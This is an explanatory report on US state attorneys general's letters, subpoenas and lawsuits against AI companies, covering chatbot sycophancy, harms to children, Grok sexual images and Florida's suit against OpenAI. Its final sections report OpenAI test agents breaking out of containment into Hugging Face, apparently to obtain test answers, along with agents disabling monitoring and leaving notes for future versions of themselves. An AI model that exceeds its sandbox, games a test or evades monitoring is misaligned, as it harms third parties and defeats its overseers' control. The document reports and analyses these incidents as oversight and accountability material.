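The companies said little in public. After the August letter, Replika told 404 Media that it shared the attorneys general's commitment to protecting children, had designed its product only for adults, and checked ages at sign-up, but it did not promise any changes. After the December letter, OpenAI said it shared the officials' concerns and Microsoft declined to comment (Friedman, *Tech Companies Should Curb 'Sycophantic and Delusional' AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*, 2025). None of the thirteen addressees appears to have published a reply by the January deadline. They may have answered privately, since the signatories had asked for emailed responses and for meetings with Pennsylvania and New Jersey (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025).

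Reuters prompted Meta's first change, which came before the August letter. Quartz reported that Meta called the passages about children erroneous and said it had removed them. At the end of August, Meta also said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers. The letter, sent only days earlier, may have contributed, but two senators had also demanded answers from the company.

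OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT at the end of September 2025. A lawsuit is a likelier cause than the attorneys general's first letter. On August 26, the day after that letter, the parents of the 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI, and the New York Times published an account of his death. The parents described specific conversations between their son and ChatGPT, while the attorneys general had mentioned OpenAI only in the list of addressees.

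Character Technologies made the most drastic change. In November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, citing news reports and regulators' questions among its reasons. This is the best evidence that officials had some influence, but the company was also facing lawsuits from families, and the Federal Trade Commission had ordered it in September to hand over information about its chatbots' effects on children. The ban came two weeks before the December letter, so only earlier pressure could have contributed.

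OpenAI published sycophancy scores with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, before either letter, so the letters did not start that practice. Its embarrassment over GPT-4o that April is enough to explain why it published the scores. OpenAI retired several versions of GPT-4o in February 2026, a month after the attorneys general's deadline. Theinnovationattorney writes that OpenAI did so because of sycophancy but gives no source.

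Private plaintiffs continued to sue. Tech Justice Law (2025), a legal advocacy group, published a complaint on behalf of Allan Brooks, who asked ChatGPT in May 2025 to explain the number pi in simple terms. According to the complaint, Brooks had no history of mental illness and did not know that OpenAI had changed the product's design since he began using it in 2023. The attorneys general cite a newspaper account of the same case in their letter. Two days after they signed it, the family of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son had killed her and himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Inside Investigator reported that the family alleged ChatGPT had confirmed the son's belief that people were plotting against him. A company has more to fear from such a suit than from a letter, because the plaintiffs can win damages and make it hand over internal documents.

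The teen protections that followed may not work well. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, with stronger safeguards around suicide and sexual conversations. In October, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said that some of the safeguards didn't work as intended and urged OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until it had a safe version for teenagers, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The previous December, the attorneys general had asked for independent testers who could publish without the company's approval, and the problems Common Sense Media reported suggest why that was one of their better requests.

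The letters probably mattered more as preparation for later cases, because they document that the companies were warned, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* points out. The multistate subpoena to OpenAI in June 2026 covered sycophancy, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. Of the eight states that sued OpenAI that October, all but Kansas had signed at least one of the two letters. States have also kept writing letters, and in August 2026 a coalition of 15 led by Iowa demanded transparency from OpenAI after its agents' break-in.

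### The objection to making policy by letter

The attorneys general gave chatbot makers 38 days, including the December holidays, to commit to sixteen demands that nobody outside their offices had debated. A state agency that wanted to impose these demands as rules would normally have to publish a draft, take comments and explain its choices, none of which the attorneys general did. Companies could also challenge an agency's rules in court, but they cannot appeal a letter, and the attorneys general can investigate any company that refuses.

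A letter also doesn't bind companies it isn't addressed to. Snap, whose chatbot is popular with teenagers, received neither letter. OpenAI raised a similar concern after the October 2026 lawsuits, saying it wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". The point is fair, but it is also convenient for a company being sued, because legislatures take years to write such policies and companies can lobby against them in the meantime.

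The attorneys general reply that they are enforcing existing rules rather than making new ones. Gibson Dunn's *NAAG Eastern Region 2025* (2025) reports that regulators at a regional meeting held between the two letters stressed that they already had plenty of authority over new technology. Matthew Platkin of New Jersey, who helped lead the December letter, said that chatbots risked breaking "a host of criminal and civil laws" and that attorneys general had to act as their states' chief law enforcement officers, Morristown Minute reported. They also argue that nobody else is doing the job. William Tong of Connecticut told Inside Investigator that states were filling an "inexcusable federal vacuum".

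This answer works for some of the demands. Nobody needs a hearing to decide that a chatbot shouldn't help a child hide missed medication from her parents. It works less well for the demands about how a company is run. No general consumer-protection law requires companies to include safety in executives' performance reviews or to keep revenue staff out of safety decisions, so those demands, though they may be sensible, are new policy.

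The signatories blur the difference between their demands and legal requirements when they write that failing to adopt adequate safeguards "may violate our respective laws". A judge would ask whether the company had treated consumers unfairly or deceived them, not whether it had followed the list. Still, a company would have a hard time explaining why it skipped one of the sixteen safeguards if it then had the kind of accident that safeguard was meant to prevent.

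## What happens when attorneys general move from letters to investigations and lawsuits?

A company can ignore a letter, but it has to answer a subpoena or a lawsuit. By December 2026, attorneys general had won few binding changes to AI models through investigations and lawsuits. In the earliest major case, Texas got a small health-care company to promise more careful advertising. xAI, which makes Grok, restricted image editing two days before California demanded that it stop producing sexual images of people without their consent. A Florida lawsuit and a multistate investigation, both targeting OpenAI, appear unresolved.

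### Texas settles over a hallucination rate

Pieces Technologies, based in Dallas, sells software that summarizes hospital patients' charts for the staff treating them. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data in real time, according to the Texas Attorney General's Office. Language models sometimes hallucinate, or confidently state something false. In a chart summary, that could be an allergy the patient doesn't have or a drug nobody prescribed. Pieces advertised a rate of under 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and under one in 100,000 for "severe" ones, Healthcare Dive reported.

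The two figures are the same rate, and its meaning depends on whether Pieces was counting statements or whole summaries. If a summary contains 30 statements and one statement in 100,000 is severely wrong, about one summary in 3,300 would contain a severe error. A hospital that generates 1,000 summaries a day would get one such summary every three or four days. If the rate applied to whole summaries, the same hospital would get one about every 100 days. The rate also depends on which errors the company classes as severe.

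A rate that low is hard to prove. Reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours. A company could have software screen the summaries instead, but then the result would depend on how many errors the software misses.

Texas attorney general Ken Paxton investigated Pieces, a healthcare AI firm, and announced in September 2024 that its figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces settled, so he never had to prove this. Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) notes that Texas's consumer-protection law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Pieces said it had not made a financial settlement.

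Pieces instead gave an assurance of voluntary compliance. The parties filed it for a district court's approval in late August, according to Holland & Knight (2024), and Texas gave up its claims over the advertised rates. Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024) reports that when Pieces advertises an accuracy figure, it must explain what the figure means and how it was calculated, or hire an outside auditor. These terms are sensible because a hospital that knows what Pieces counted can work out how many errors to expect.

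Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and that its stated hallucination rate was accurate. It also accused Paxton's office of misrepresenting the agreement in the press release. Paxton had announced that the company's claims put "the public interest at risk", but Pieces said the agreement covered only the hallucination rate. Attorneys general write their own announcements, so the signed terms are a better guide to what a company has conceded.

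The assurance lasts five years, until 2029, though Pieces said that Texas could end it on request after one year. It governs what Pieces tells customers and does not require the model to make fewer mistakes. Pieces could comply by deleting the one-in-100,000 figure from its advertising. Few AI companies advertise a safety claim that precise, so Texas had an unusually easy target.

### California and the Grok images

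Around the end of 2025, people began using Grok to "undress" women and children in ordinary photographs from the internet. The California Attorney General's Office said in *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) that xAI had built a "spicy mode" for explicit images and used it as a selling point. The office cited an analysis of 20,000 images Grok generated between Christmas and New Year's. More than half showed people in minimal clothing, and some of those people appeared to be children.

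On Wednesday, January 14, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of xAI over Grok's sexual images, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). Late that day, xAI said it had limited image editing for all Grok users. Bonta sent his cease-and-desist letter on Friday, so it cannot have caused the restrictions. Announcing the investigation might have hastened them, but authorities around the world were already taking action against xAI, according to Reuters' *California AG sends cease and desist letter to xAI on deepfake images* (2026). Similarly, X had already corrected Grok's false ballot deadlines in 2024 when the secretaries of state wrote about them.

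Bonta demanded that xAI stop creating sexually explicit images of real people who had not consented, stop helping others create or publish them, and stop producing any sexual images of children. He gave the company five days to confirm what it was doing in response. He cited a civil statute on sexual deepfakes, criminal laws on child sexual abuse material and intimate images, and the state's consumer-protection law. These laws offer a more direct route than a deception claim, because California would not need to find a false promise in xAI's advertising.

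Compliance is also easier to define for sexual images of children than for chatbot flattery. In their December 2025 letter on chatbots, the attorneys general had to ask for "reasonable and appropriate" tests because nobody agrees on how much flattery is too much. The law allows no sexual images of children. No filter can guarantee that it will block every one, but engineers can attempt forbidden edits with photographs of consenting adults and count how many get through.

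Bonta's demands may not cover many of the images that caused the outcry. They concern "sexually explicit" material and, for children, images of sexual conduct. A fake picture of a woman in a bikini is humiliating, but it may not meet either description. xAI could also argue that the user who typed the request created the image. California would reply that xAI's own model generated it, so xAI did more than store other people's pictures. After receiving the letter, xAI could hardly claim not to know what users were doing.

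Attorneys general from other states also wrote jointly to xAI. Their letter added political pressure, but California had already named the statutes and set a five-day deadline. It is unclear whether xAI confirmed its steps in time, or where California's investigation stood in December 2026.

### Florida takes OpenAI to court

States have begun suing chatbot makers. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, alleging that its Character.AI chatbots had exposed children to sexual content and encouraged self-harm. The company had barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations two months earlier, but a state can still seek penalties for what happened before such a change.

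On June 1, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly dangerous design, according to Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026). Attorney General James Uthmeier filed the civil suit in Highlands County against five OpenAI entities and chief executive Sam Altman. He was also conducting a separate criminal investigation of the company.

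The suit followed two sets of killings. In 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that the accused student asked ChatGPT how many victims would bring national attention and when the student union was busiest. Minutes before the attack, ChatGPT allegedly told him how to operate his handgun. In 2026 two graduate students at the University of South Florida were killed, and the accused man allegedly asked ChatGPT how to dispose of bodies. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) calls both cases shootings, but the complaint describes only the first as one.

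Uthmeier brought ten counts, including negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Four counts rest on the state's consumer-protection law, under which a willful violation can cost up to $10,000. Willful violations include those where the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

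The killings matter most to the negligence counts, where Florida must show that OpenAI's carelessness contributed to the harm. A court could reasonably decide that a man planning a massacre would have learned how his gun worked anyway. The deception count depends on whether OpenAI's statements to consumers were misleading and whether they mattered to people deciding to use ChatGPT, so it doesn't require Florida to settle what the gunman would have learned otherwise.

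Uthmeier's examples of deception vary in strength. He quotes Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Courts often dismiss such boasts as puffery, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable buyer to take literally. Uthmeier also objects that OpenAI's advertisements don't disclose that ChatGPT makes mistakes. OpenAI will presumably point out that ChatGPT itself displays such a notice.

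The allegations about testing are more serious. Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to a day before a Google model's, and gave it one week of safety evaluation when it needed months. Altman allegedly overruled safety staff who wanted more time. If OpenAI was telling the public at the time that safety was "core to our mission", Florida could compare a specific claim with a specific decision, much as Texas did with Pieces. Altman is a defendant partly because Florida alleges that he made some of these decisions himself.

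Uthmeier also relies on a federal law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires online services to get a parent's consent before knowingly collecting personal information from a child under 13. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT, that the free version has no age check, and that OpenAI does not get parents' consent. The state treats the alleged COPPA violation as an unfair practice under Florida law.

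Florida's evidence comes almost entirely from public sources. The office's account of OpenAI's internal affairs relies on statements by former employees, testimony from Elon Musk's suit against the company, and a *New Yorker* article based on more than a hundred interviews. The office tells the court that it alleges everything except the defendants' public statements "upon information and belief", meaning that it believes these claims but doesn't know them first-hand. Some of the research concerns chatbots in general. In one example, a chatbot cheerfully endorses a trip to the woods for a girl who says she hears voices, but the office doesn't say which company made the chatbot.

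### OpenAI's defense and the fight over the court

OpenAI says ChatGPT gave the accused Florida State gunman only factual information and isn't responsible for the shooting. After Florida sued, the company added that its models had repeatedly encouraged the individuals to seek real-world support and that it had cooperated with police in both cases.

OpenAI has developed this defense further in three private lawsuits over the shooting. In October 2026 it asked a federal court to dismiss them, arguing that a chatbot isn't liable when somebody uses facts to commit a crime and that ChatGPT isn't a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The second argument matters because strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, generally applies only to products. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reported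 that a victim's widow has told the court the First Amendment can't protect the company. Florida will probably face the same defenses, so these cases could indicate how the state's negligence and product claims will fare.

The factual-information defense is strongest for answers that anyone could find in a gun manual or on a campus website, and weaker for the alleged answer about the minimum number of victims needed to attract national coverage. ChatGPT also received all the questions from the same person, whereas a manual or website has no way to connect them. The defense doesn't address the claims about advertising or children's data.

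OpenAI first tried to move Florida's case to federal court, arguing that the complaint's references to COPPA raised questions of federal law. On July 10 the state asked Judge Aileen Cannon, who had been assigned the case, to send it back to state court, saying it was "not asserting a cause of action under COPPA", according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Florida had prepared for this dispute by disclaiming any federal claim in its original complaint.

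Florida succeeded in returning its case to state court. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported on September 10 that the federal court lacked jurisdiction over consumer-protection claims based on a violation of federal law. OpenAI also could not rely on complete preemption, a doctrine that turns a state claim into a federal one when federal law takes over the whole subject. The ruling didn't decide whether OpenAI had done anything wrong, but it gives other states that cite COPPA in a similar way a good argument for staying in their own courts. OpenAI's attempt to move the case to federal court delayed it by about three months.

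### The request to stop new models

On September 28, Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. He also asked the court to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, ban misleading claims about its safety and accuracy, and stop it from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). If the judge granted the injunction, OpenAI would have to change its products before a trial.

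Some of Florida's requests follow more closely from its lawsuit than others. A ban on misleading safety claims, or on collecting young children's data without consent, would stop conduct that the state complained about in June. The request to halt new models has a weaker connection to the lawsuit. The June complaint concerns what ChatGPT told users and how OpenAI marketed it, while the new evidence includes break-ins by OpenAI's agents, among them July's intrusion at Hugging Face. A judge might well find those incidents alarming and still question their relevance to the claims in the case.

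Florida judges grant a temporary injunction only when the plaintiff will probably win, later remedies would not repair the harm, and the order would serve the public interest. Uthmeier can argue that no later payment could repair a teenager's death. But OpenAI develops its models in California for users worldwide, and a county judge may hesitate to halt that work under Florida's consumer-protection law. Someone would also have to define "independent" guardrails and decide whether OpenAI had them.

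Uthmeier also objected to ChatGPT's humanlike manner, including its use of the first person. Compliance with an order against using the first person would be easy to check, because anyone can count how often a chatbot writes "I". But the order might not help much, because Florida blames both flattery and the pretense of being human for drawing users in, and a chatbot that never wrote "I" could still agree with everything a user said.

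Uthmeier also relied on Altman's public support for slowing AI development. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," his office wrote in the motion, and he invited Altman to join the request. Altman's support for rules that bind every developer doesn't amount to consent to an order against one, though it does put him in an awkward position. Uthmeier's more practical argument was that OpenAI can't properly regulate its own technology, Walker and Lotz (2026) reported in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*.

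No ruling on the motion appears to have followed by early December.

### What can a subpoena uncover?

On June 12, 2026, eleven days after Florida sued, a coalition of attorneys general from other states took the slower route of serving OpenAI with a subpoena. It covered advertising, user engagement and retention, consumer and health data, minors and seniors, deep learning models, sycophancy and company policies, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account quoted in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026). OpenAI said that it would respond "constructively" and that it already had protections, including a system that predicts users' ages, parental tools and a ban on advertising targeted at children.

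The coalition has not published a list of its members. Press reports put the number at 42. The Associated Press asked a dozen attorneys general for details, and none replied. Forty-two attorneys general also signed the December 2025 letter, but the matching number doesn't prove that the same states are involved.

The timing gave the states extra leverage. OpenAI had filed for a public stock offering only days earlier. Companies that sell shares to the public generally have to disclose significant legal proceedings, including ones they know a government is planning, so a broad state investigation could worry investors before any state proved a violation.

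A company answering a letter can decide what to include, but a subpoena requires it to search its records on subjects the attorney general chooses and hand over what it finds, subject to legal objections. Those records could help settle whether ChatGPT became sycophantic by accident or by design.

A company can test a new model by giving it to a small share of users and checking whether they return more often than users of the old model. Suppose a more agreeable version kept people talking longer, safety staff objected, and executives released it anyway. Records of the test results, objections and launch decision would be far better evidence of intent than a transcript of ChatGPT flattering somebody. If the records showed that nobody had noticed the problem before launch, the states would have a weaker case for calling it deliberate.

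Internal records can also show how common a problem is. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the ChatGPT conversations of Allan Brooks, who came to believe he had made a mathematical breakthrough. According to the Florida Attorney General's Office, ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of the messages and flattered him in 91%. These figures come from one user whose experience was bad enough to end in a lawsuit, but OpenAI could run the same count on millions of conversations. A subpoena would normally cover any count the company had already made, but it might not force the company to make a new one.

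The questions about minors could produce equally useful evidence. COPPA covers a general service such as ChatGPT only if the company actually knows it is collecting a child's information. If OpenAI's age-prediction system had marked many accounts as probably belonging to children under 13, a state could argue that the company knew. OpenAI would answer that a prediction isn't knowledge. The state's argument could also discourage companies from estimating ages at all, so states should be careful about treating a safety tool as an admission.

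Attorneys general can also use records to check whether a company kept its promises. OpenAI said it would give 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to keep advanced AI under human control. Florida alleges that the team got 1% to 2%, citing a magazine article. Computing logs and budgets would settle the matter, possibly in OpenAI's favor.

### Why most of it stays confidential

The public may never see the records an attorney general obtains by investigative subpoena. Many state laws restrict what the office can disclose without the company's consent or a court's permission, and public-records laws commonly exempt trade secrets and the files of open investigations. Some of this secrecy is justified, since the records may contain users' private conversations or descriptions of how to defeat a model's safeguards. Secrecy also protects companies that turn out to have done nothing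 wrong.

A lawsuit makes some of the evidence public, but often not right away. When 33 states sued Meta over Instagram in October 2023, they blacked out much of their complaint. In a less redacted version released the next month, the states alleged that Meta had received more than 1.1 million reports of users under 13 since early 2019. Judges can also order both sides to keep sensitive documents confidential, and a settlement before trial may leave those documents sealed for good.

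Florida could quote the diary of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, because he had to read from it to a jury in Musk's trial. The multistate investigation has not made anything comparable public. Nine more states have since sued OpenAI, but it is unclear whether any of them used records from the June subpoena. If the coalition closes its investigation without a lawsuit or settlement, outsiders will have little way to tell whether the states found no wrongdoing in the records or gave up.

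## How did states respond when OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face?

Fifteen Republican attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August 2026, asking it to keep its records and stop one kind of hacking test. Alabama, California and Delaware later subpoenaed the company, and California sued it in November. As of early December, no court appears to have ordered OpenAI to change how it tests models. OpenAI tightened its testing, but it had acknowledged the need for better safeguards before receiving the letter.

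In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when its agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, apparently to get the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's report on California's complaint. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

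Until then, state officials had mostly complained about what chatbots told voters, children and distressed users. This time no customer had asked the agents for anything, and one of the two OpenAI models behind them was still unreleased.

### The letter of August 3

Iowa's Brenna Bird led a group of fifteen attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman thirteen days after the company disclosed the break-in. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent the letter on its own letterhead. The group included no Democrats and was less than half the size that the National Association of Attorneys General requires for use of its letterhead.

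The signers argued that OpenAI had ignored warnings. They cited press reports that monitoring systems had become disconnected during earlier tests and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from several tests at once. These reports, which relied partly on unnamed sources, justified an investigation but did not prove that executives knew a break-in was likely.

The attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of material, which cover four subjects:

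- The July break-in: the intrusion itself, how OpenAI learned of it, the unreleased model, and OpenAI's reviews and public statements.
- Other incidents: earlier intrusions by its agents, cases where models used other people's credentials, and notes that an agent had apparently left for future versions of itself.
- Testing: current and past evaluations of advanced hacking, and the policies meant to keep any evaluation safe.
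- People: concerns and recommendations about safeguards, and the staff who were involved or knew.

The signers did not ask OpenAI to hand over any of this. The Iowa Attorney General announced the letter as a demand for "transparency and accountability", but they asked the company no questions and set no deadline.

They did warn that losing the material could lead to "spoliation sanctions", a court's penalties for destroying evidence. This matters more for an AI developer than for most businesses, because engineers may overwrite older versions of a model as they train it and have good reason to delete bulky test logs. The letter covers everything relating to the unreleased model, which arguably includes the model itself. Logs only record what happened the first time, but if OpenAI kept the version that took part in the break-in, an independent expert could run the test again under different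 conditions.

The attorneys general used their firmest language about employees. They "asked" OpenAI to keep records and stop tests, but they "demanded" that nobody at OpenAI suffer for protected whistleblowing or for reporting "unlawful or harmful activities". The demand about harmful activities probably goes further than existing law, since an employee who reports a harmful but legal test may have no legal protection. The attorneys general could ask OpenAI to protect that employee anyway, but their letter could not legally require it.

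### Would stopping the tests have made anyone safer?

The attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop internal evaluations that prompt its models "to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", a phrase from OpenAI's own description of the test. OpenAI could resume once it showed that it could run such tests "in a controlled and responsible way". The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out that the request was narrower than the press coverage suggested. OpenAI could still train and release models and test them in other ways.

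A pause would have prevented a repeat of the July test while OpenAI repaired its defenses. In that test, advanced models were instructed to attack and ran without production safeguards against hacking. Repeating it in an environment that had just failed would be hard to defend, and a pause of a few weeks would do little harm.

But pausing hacking tests would not necessarily have stopped other kinds of misbehavior. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally for its own work had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone.

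A long halt to these evaluations would have created a different danger. Developers run them to learn whether a model could help a criminal break into, say, a hospital's network, and they turn off the usual safeguards to see what the model could do if somebody got around them. Skipping the tests doesn't make a model less capable. Suppose a model completes 20% of a set of break-in tasks and its untested successor would complete 70%. A company that expected modest progress might release the successor with the old safeguards, and criminals could discover its new abilities before the company did.

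The request is also hard to reconcile with the December 2025 letter to chatbot makers, in which attorneys general, including those of Iowa and Pennsylvania, asked for more safety testing before release. Eight months later, the same two offices asked OpenAI to suspend tests of one of the most dangerous things a model can do. The two requests are compatible only if the suspension is short or OpenAI holds back new models until testing resumes, and the signers did not ask for either.

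They also did not say who would decide whether OpenAI had met their condition, or on what evidence. They could have specified a test environment with no route to outside networks, an independent check of that environment beforehand, a person watching who can stop the test, and prompt notice to the authorities if an agent gets out. These requirements would reduce the danger and still allow the measurements.

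Even the first of these is disputed. The Next Web reports that AI companies are still debating whether test environments should connect to the internet at all. Real attacks happen over networks, so a closed test may understate what a model can do. A company can allow for that drawback when interpreting the results, and people outside the company should not have to bear the risk of a more realistic test.

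Human monitoring would also change current practice. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models under test, or restrain the models through prompts.

OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly that it stopped the tests. In the second half of August, it said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*. None of the fifteen appears to have said whether these steps were enough.

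### Alabama demands the records

Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, was the first of the fifteen attorneys general to follow the letter with a subpoena over the break-in. His office issued it on August 20 and announced it four days later. The Next Web found that six of the subpoena's sixteen requests repeat the letter almost word for word. But the subpoena required OpenAI to produce the material as well as keep it.

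The demands go well beyond the events of July. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) defines "OpenAI" as six named entities and their employees, board members and affiliates. Alabama wants documents on any other unauthorized intrusion by an OpenAI model, with no starting date. It also wants material on concerns that safety policies were lacking. This could produce evidence that OpenAI knew about a gap, such as an employee's warning that nobody was watching a test.

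The subpoena defines the break-in by reference to two web pages as they appeared on specific dates in August, so its scope would stay the same if OpenAI or Hugging Face later edited its account.

None of Alabama's sixteen requests mentions the state's consumers. Alabama asks about harm to "any person", wherever that person lives. The Next Web calls this the obvious ground for OpenAI to contest the requests' scope. Marshall argues in the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) that OpenAI's failure to control its products may put the state's residents at continuing risk. That is a reasonable basis for asking questions, but he would need to show more to prove that OpenAI deceived or mistreated anyone in Alabama.

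Marshall's announcement also describes a "massive" data breach, but according to Xinhua's summary of Hugging Face's account, the agents reached only five customer datasets and no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. The number of agents and how long they went unnoticed by OpenAI are more alarming than the amount of data they reached.

OpenAI's answer was due on September 14. Neither side appears to have made public what the company handed over.

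### The whistleblower demand and the October dismissals

The Next Web argues that Alabama's request for the names of everyone who had raised a concern about *any* model test works together with the whistleblower demand. With the names, investigators can interview those people without going through their managers, and OpenAI would find it harder to punish them quietly.

The request could also discourage employees from raising concerns. OpenAI's lawyers would have to list the employees who had complained, and an engineer may hesitate to question an upcoming test if that means being named in a state investigation. Alabama could have first asked for the complaints with names replaced by codes, then sought the identities of only the few people it needed to interview.

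News emerged around the start of October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, a company spokesperson said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". One of the three confirmed that they had been OpenAI's contact with two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, during reviews of the Hugging Face incident.

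The three safety researchers OpenAI fired dispute its account and accuse it of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company told him the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

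Public accounts disagree about what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share, so it is unclear whether the whistleblower demand covers these dismissals. Whistleblower laws usually protect reports to the government or a supervisor, not to an outside evaluator. The attorneys general had also asked OpenAI to protect anyone who reported harmful activities, without specifying who had to receive the report. None of them appears to have accused OpenAI of defying the demand.

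### California investigates and then sues

California opened its investigation in September 2026, Duball reports. On October 1, the California Attorney General's Office wrote in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it had served OpenAI with the subpoena the day before and had announced the investigation "last month".

Bonta announced the investigation in the first days of September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) summarized Politico's report of it on September 6. Bonta told Politico that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", so less formal contact probably began earlier.

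Bonta holds that a developer's legal duties begin before release. When he announced the subpoena, he said companies must ensure their models do not carry out or enable cyberattacks during testing and development as well as after deployment, according to Duball. He also called frontier models legitimate tools for cyber defense, and he does not appear to have asked OpenAI to stop measuring what they can do.

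Delaware then issued its own investigative subpoena, Baker (2026) reported on November 2 in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, are Democrats, so officials from both parties were now investigating the incident, though separately.

On November 16, 47 days after serving the September subpoena, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit appears to be the first by a state over the incident, according to a BBC report cited in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). In September, Florida had cited the break-in, but in a case it had already brought over ChatGPT.

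Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. Johnson reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, a state can get little more from a subpoena than from a letter when the company is slow and the state does not ask a judge to enforce the subpoena.

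The investigation does seem to have uncovered incidents that OpenAI had not made public. According to Xinhua, California alleges that OpenAI admitted to state investigators that agents had slipped out of its control more than 80 times during testing, while the company had disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

The number of alleged incidents is hard to interpret because "loss of control" could mean anything from a brief, harmless breach of a rule to the attack on Hugging Face. Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, describes the same allegation as more than 80 escapes from containment, which sounds more serious. A list giving each incident's date, the system affected and the damage would show how many were dangerous.

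### What OpenAI said and did

OpenAI disclosed the break-in on July 21. In its blog post, quoted by KQED, it acknowledged that it needed stronger protections during evaluations and better monitoring of internal tests. City & State PA (2026) reported that OpenAI also said it would work with Hugging Face on a forensic investigation.

After Alabama announced its subpoena, OpenAI said it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and would share a technical report with government authorities. It published a report on August 26, two days after Alabama's announcement, so the subpoena probably did not prompt the review behind it. The company acknowledged that its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them, and described more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring. According to Xinhua, OpenAI also said the incident had not affected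 customer data. OpenAI presumably meant its own customers, since the agents had reached five datasets belonging to Hugging Face customers.

On September 30, the day California served its subpoena, OpenAI said it had sent incident notices to 100 third parties. Duball reports that the notices covered cases where models had bypassed security controls, might have made an online service less available, or had otherwise harmed a website or service. A business that receives one can search its records for damage and change its passwords. But OpenAI chose the criteria, and they might not cover an AI agent's failed attempt to break in if it did no harm, which the business might still want to know about.

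The number of notices is not directly comparable with California's count of more than 80 incidents, because one incident can affect several third parties and an agent can break out of a test without touching anyone else's systems.

OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by saying that California seemed to be singling it out "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". Spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports and created a framework for recognizing when agents depart from its instructions or goals. He said OpenAI would keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide safety standards.

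### Which laws could OpenAI have broken?

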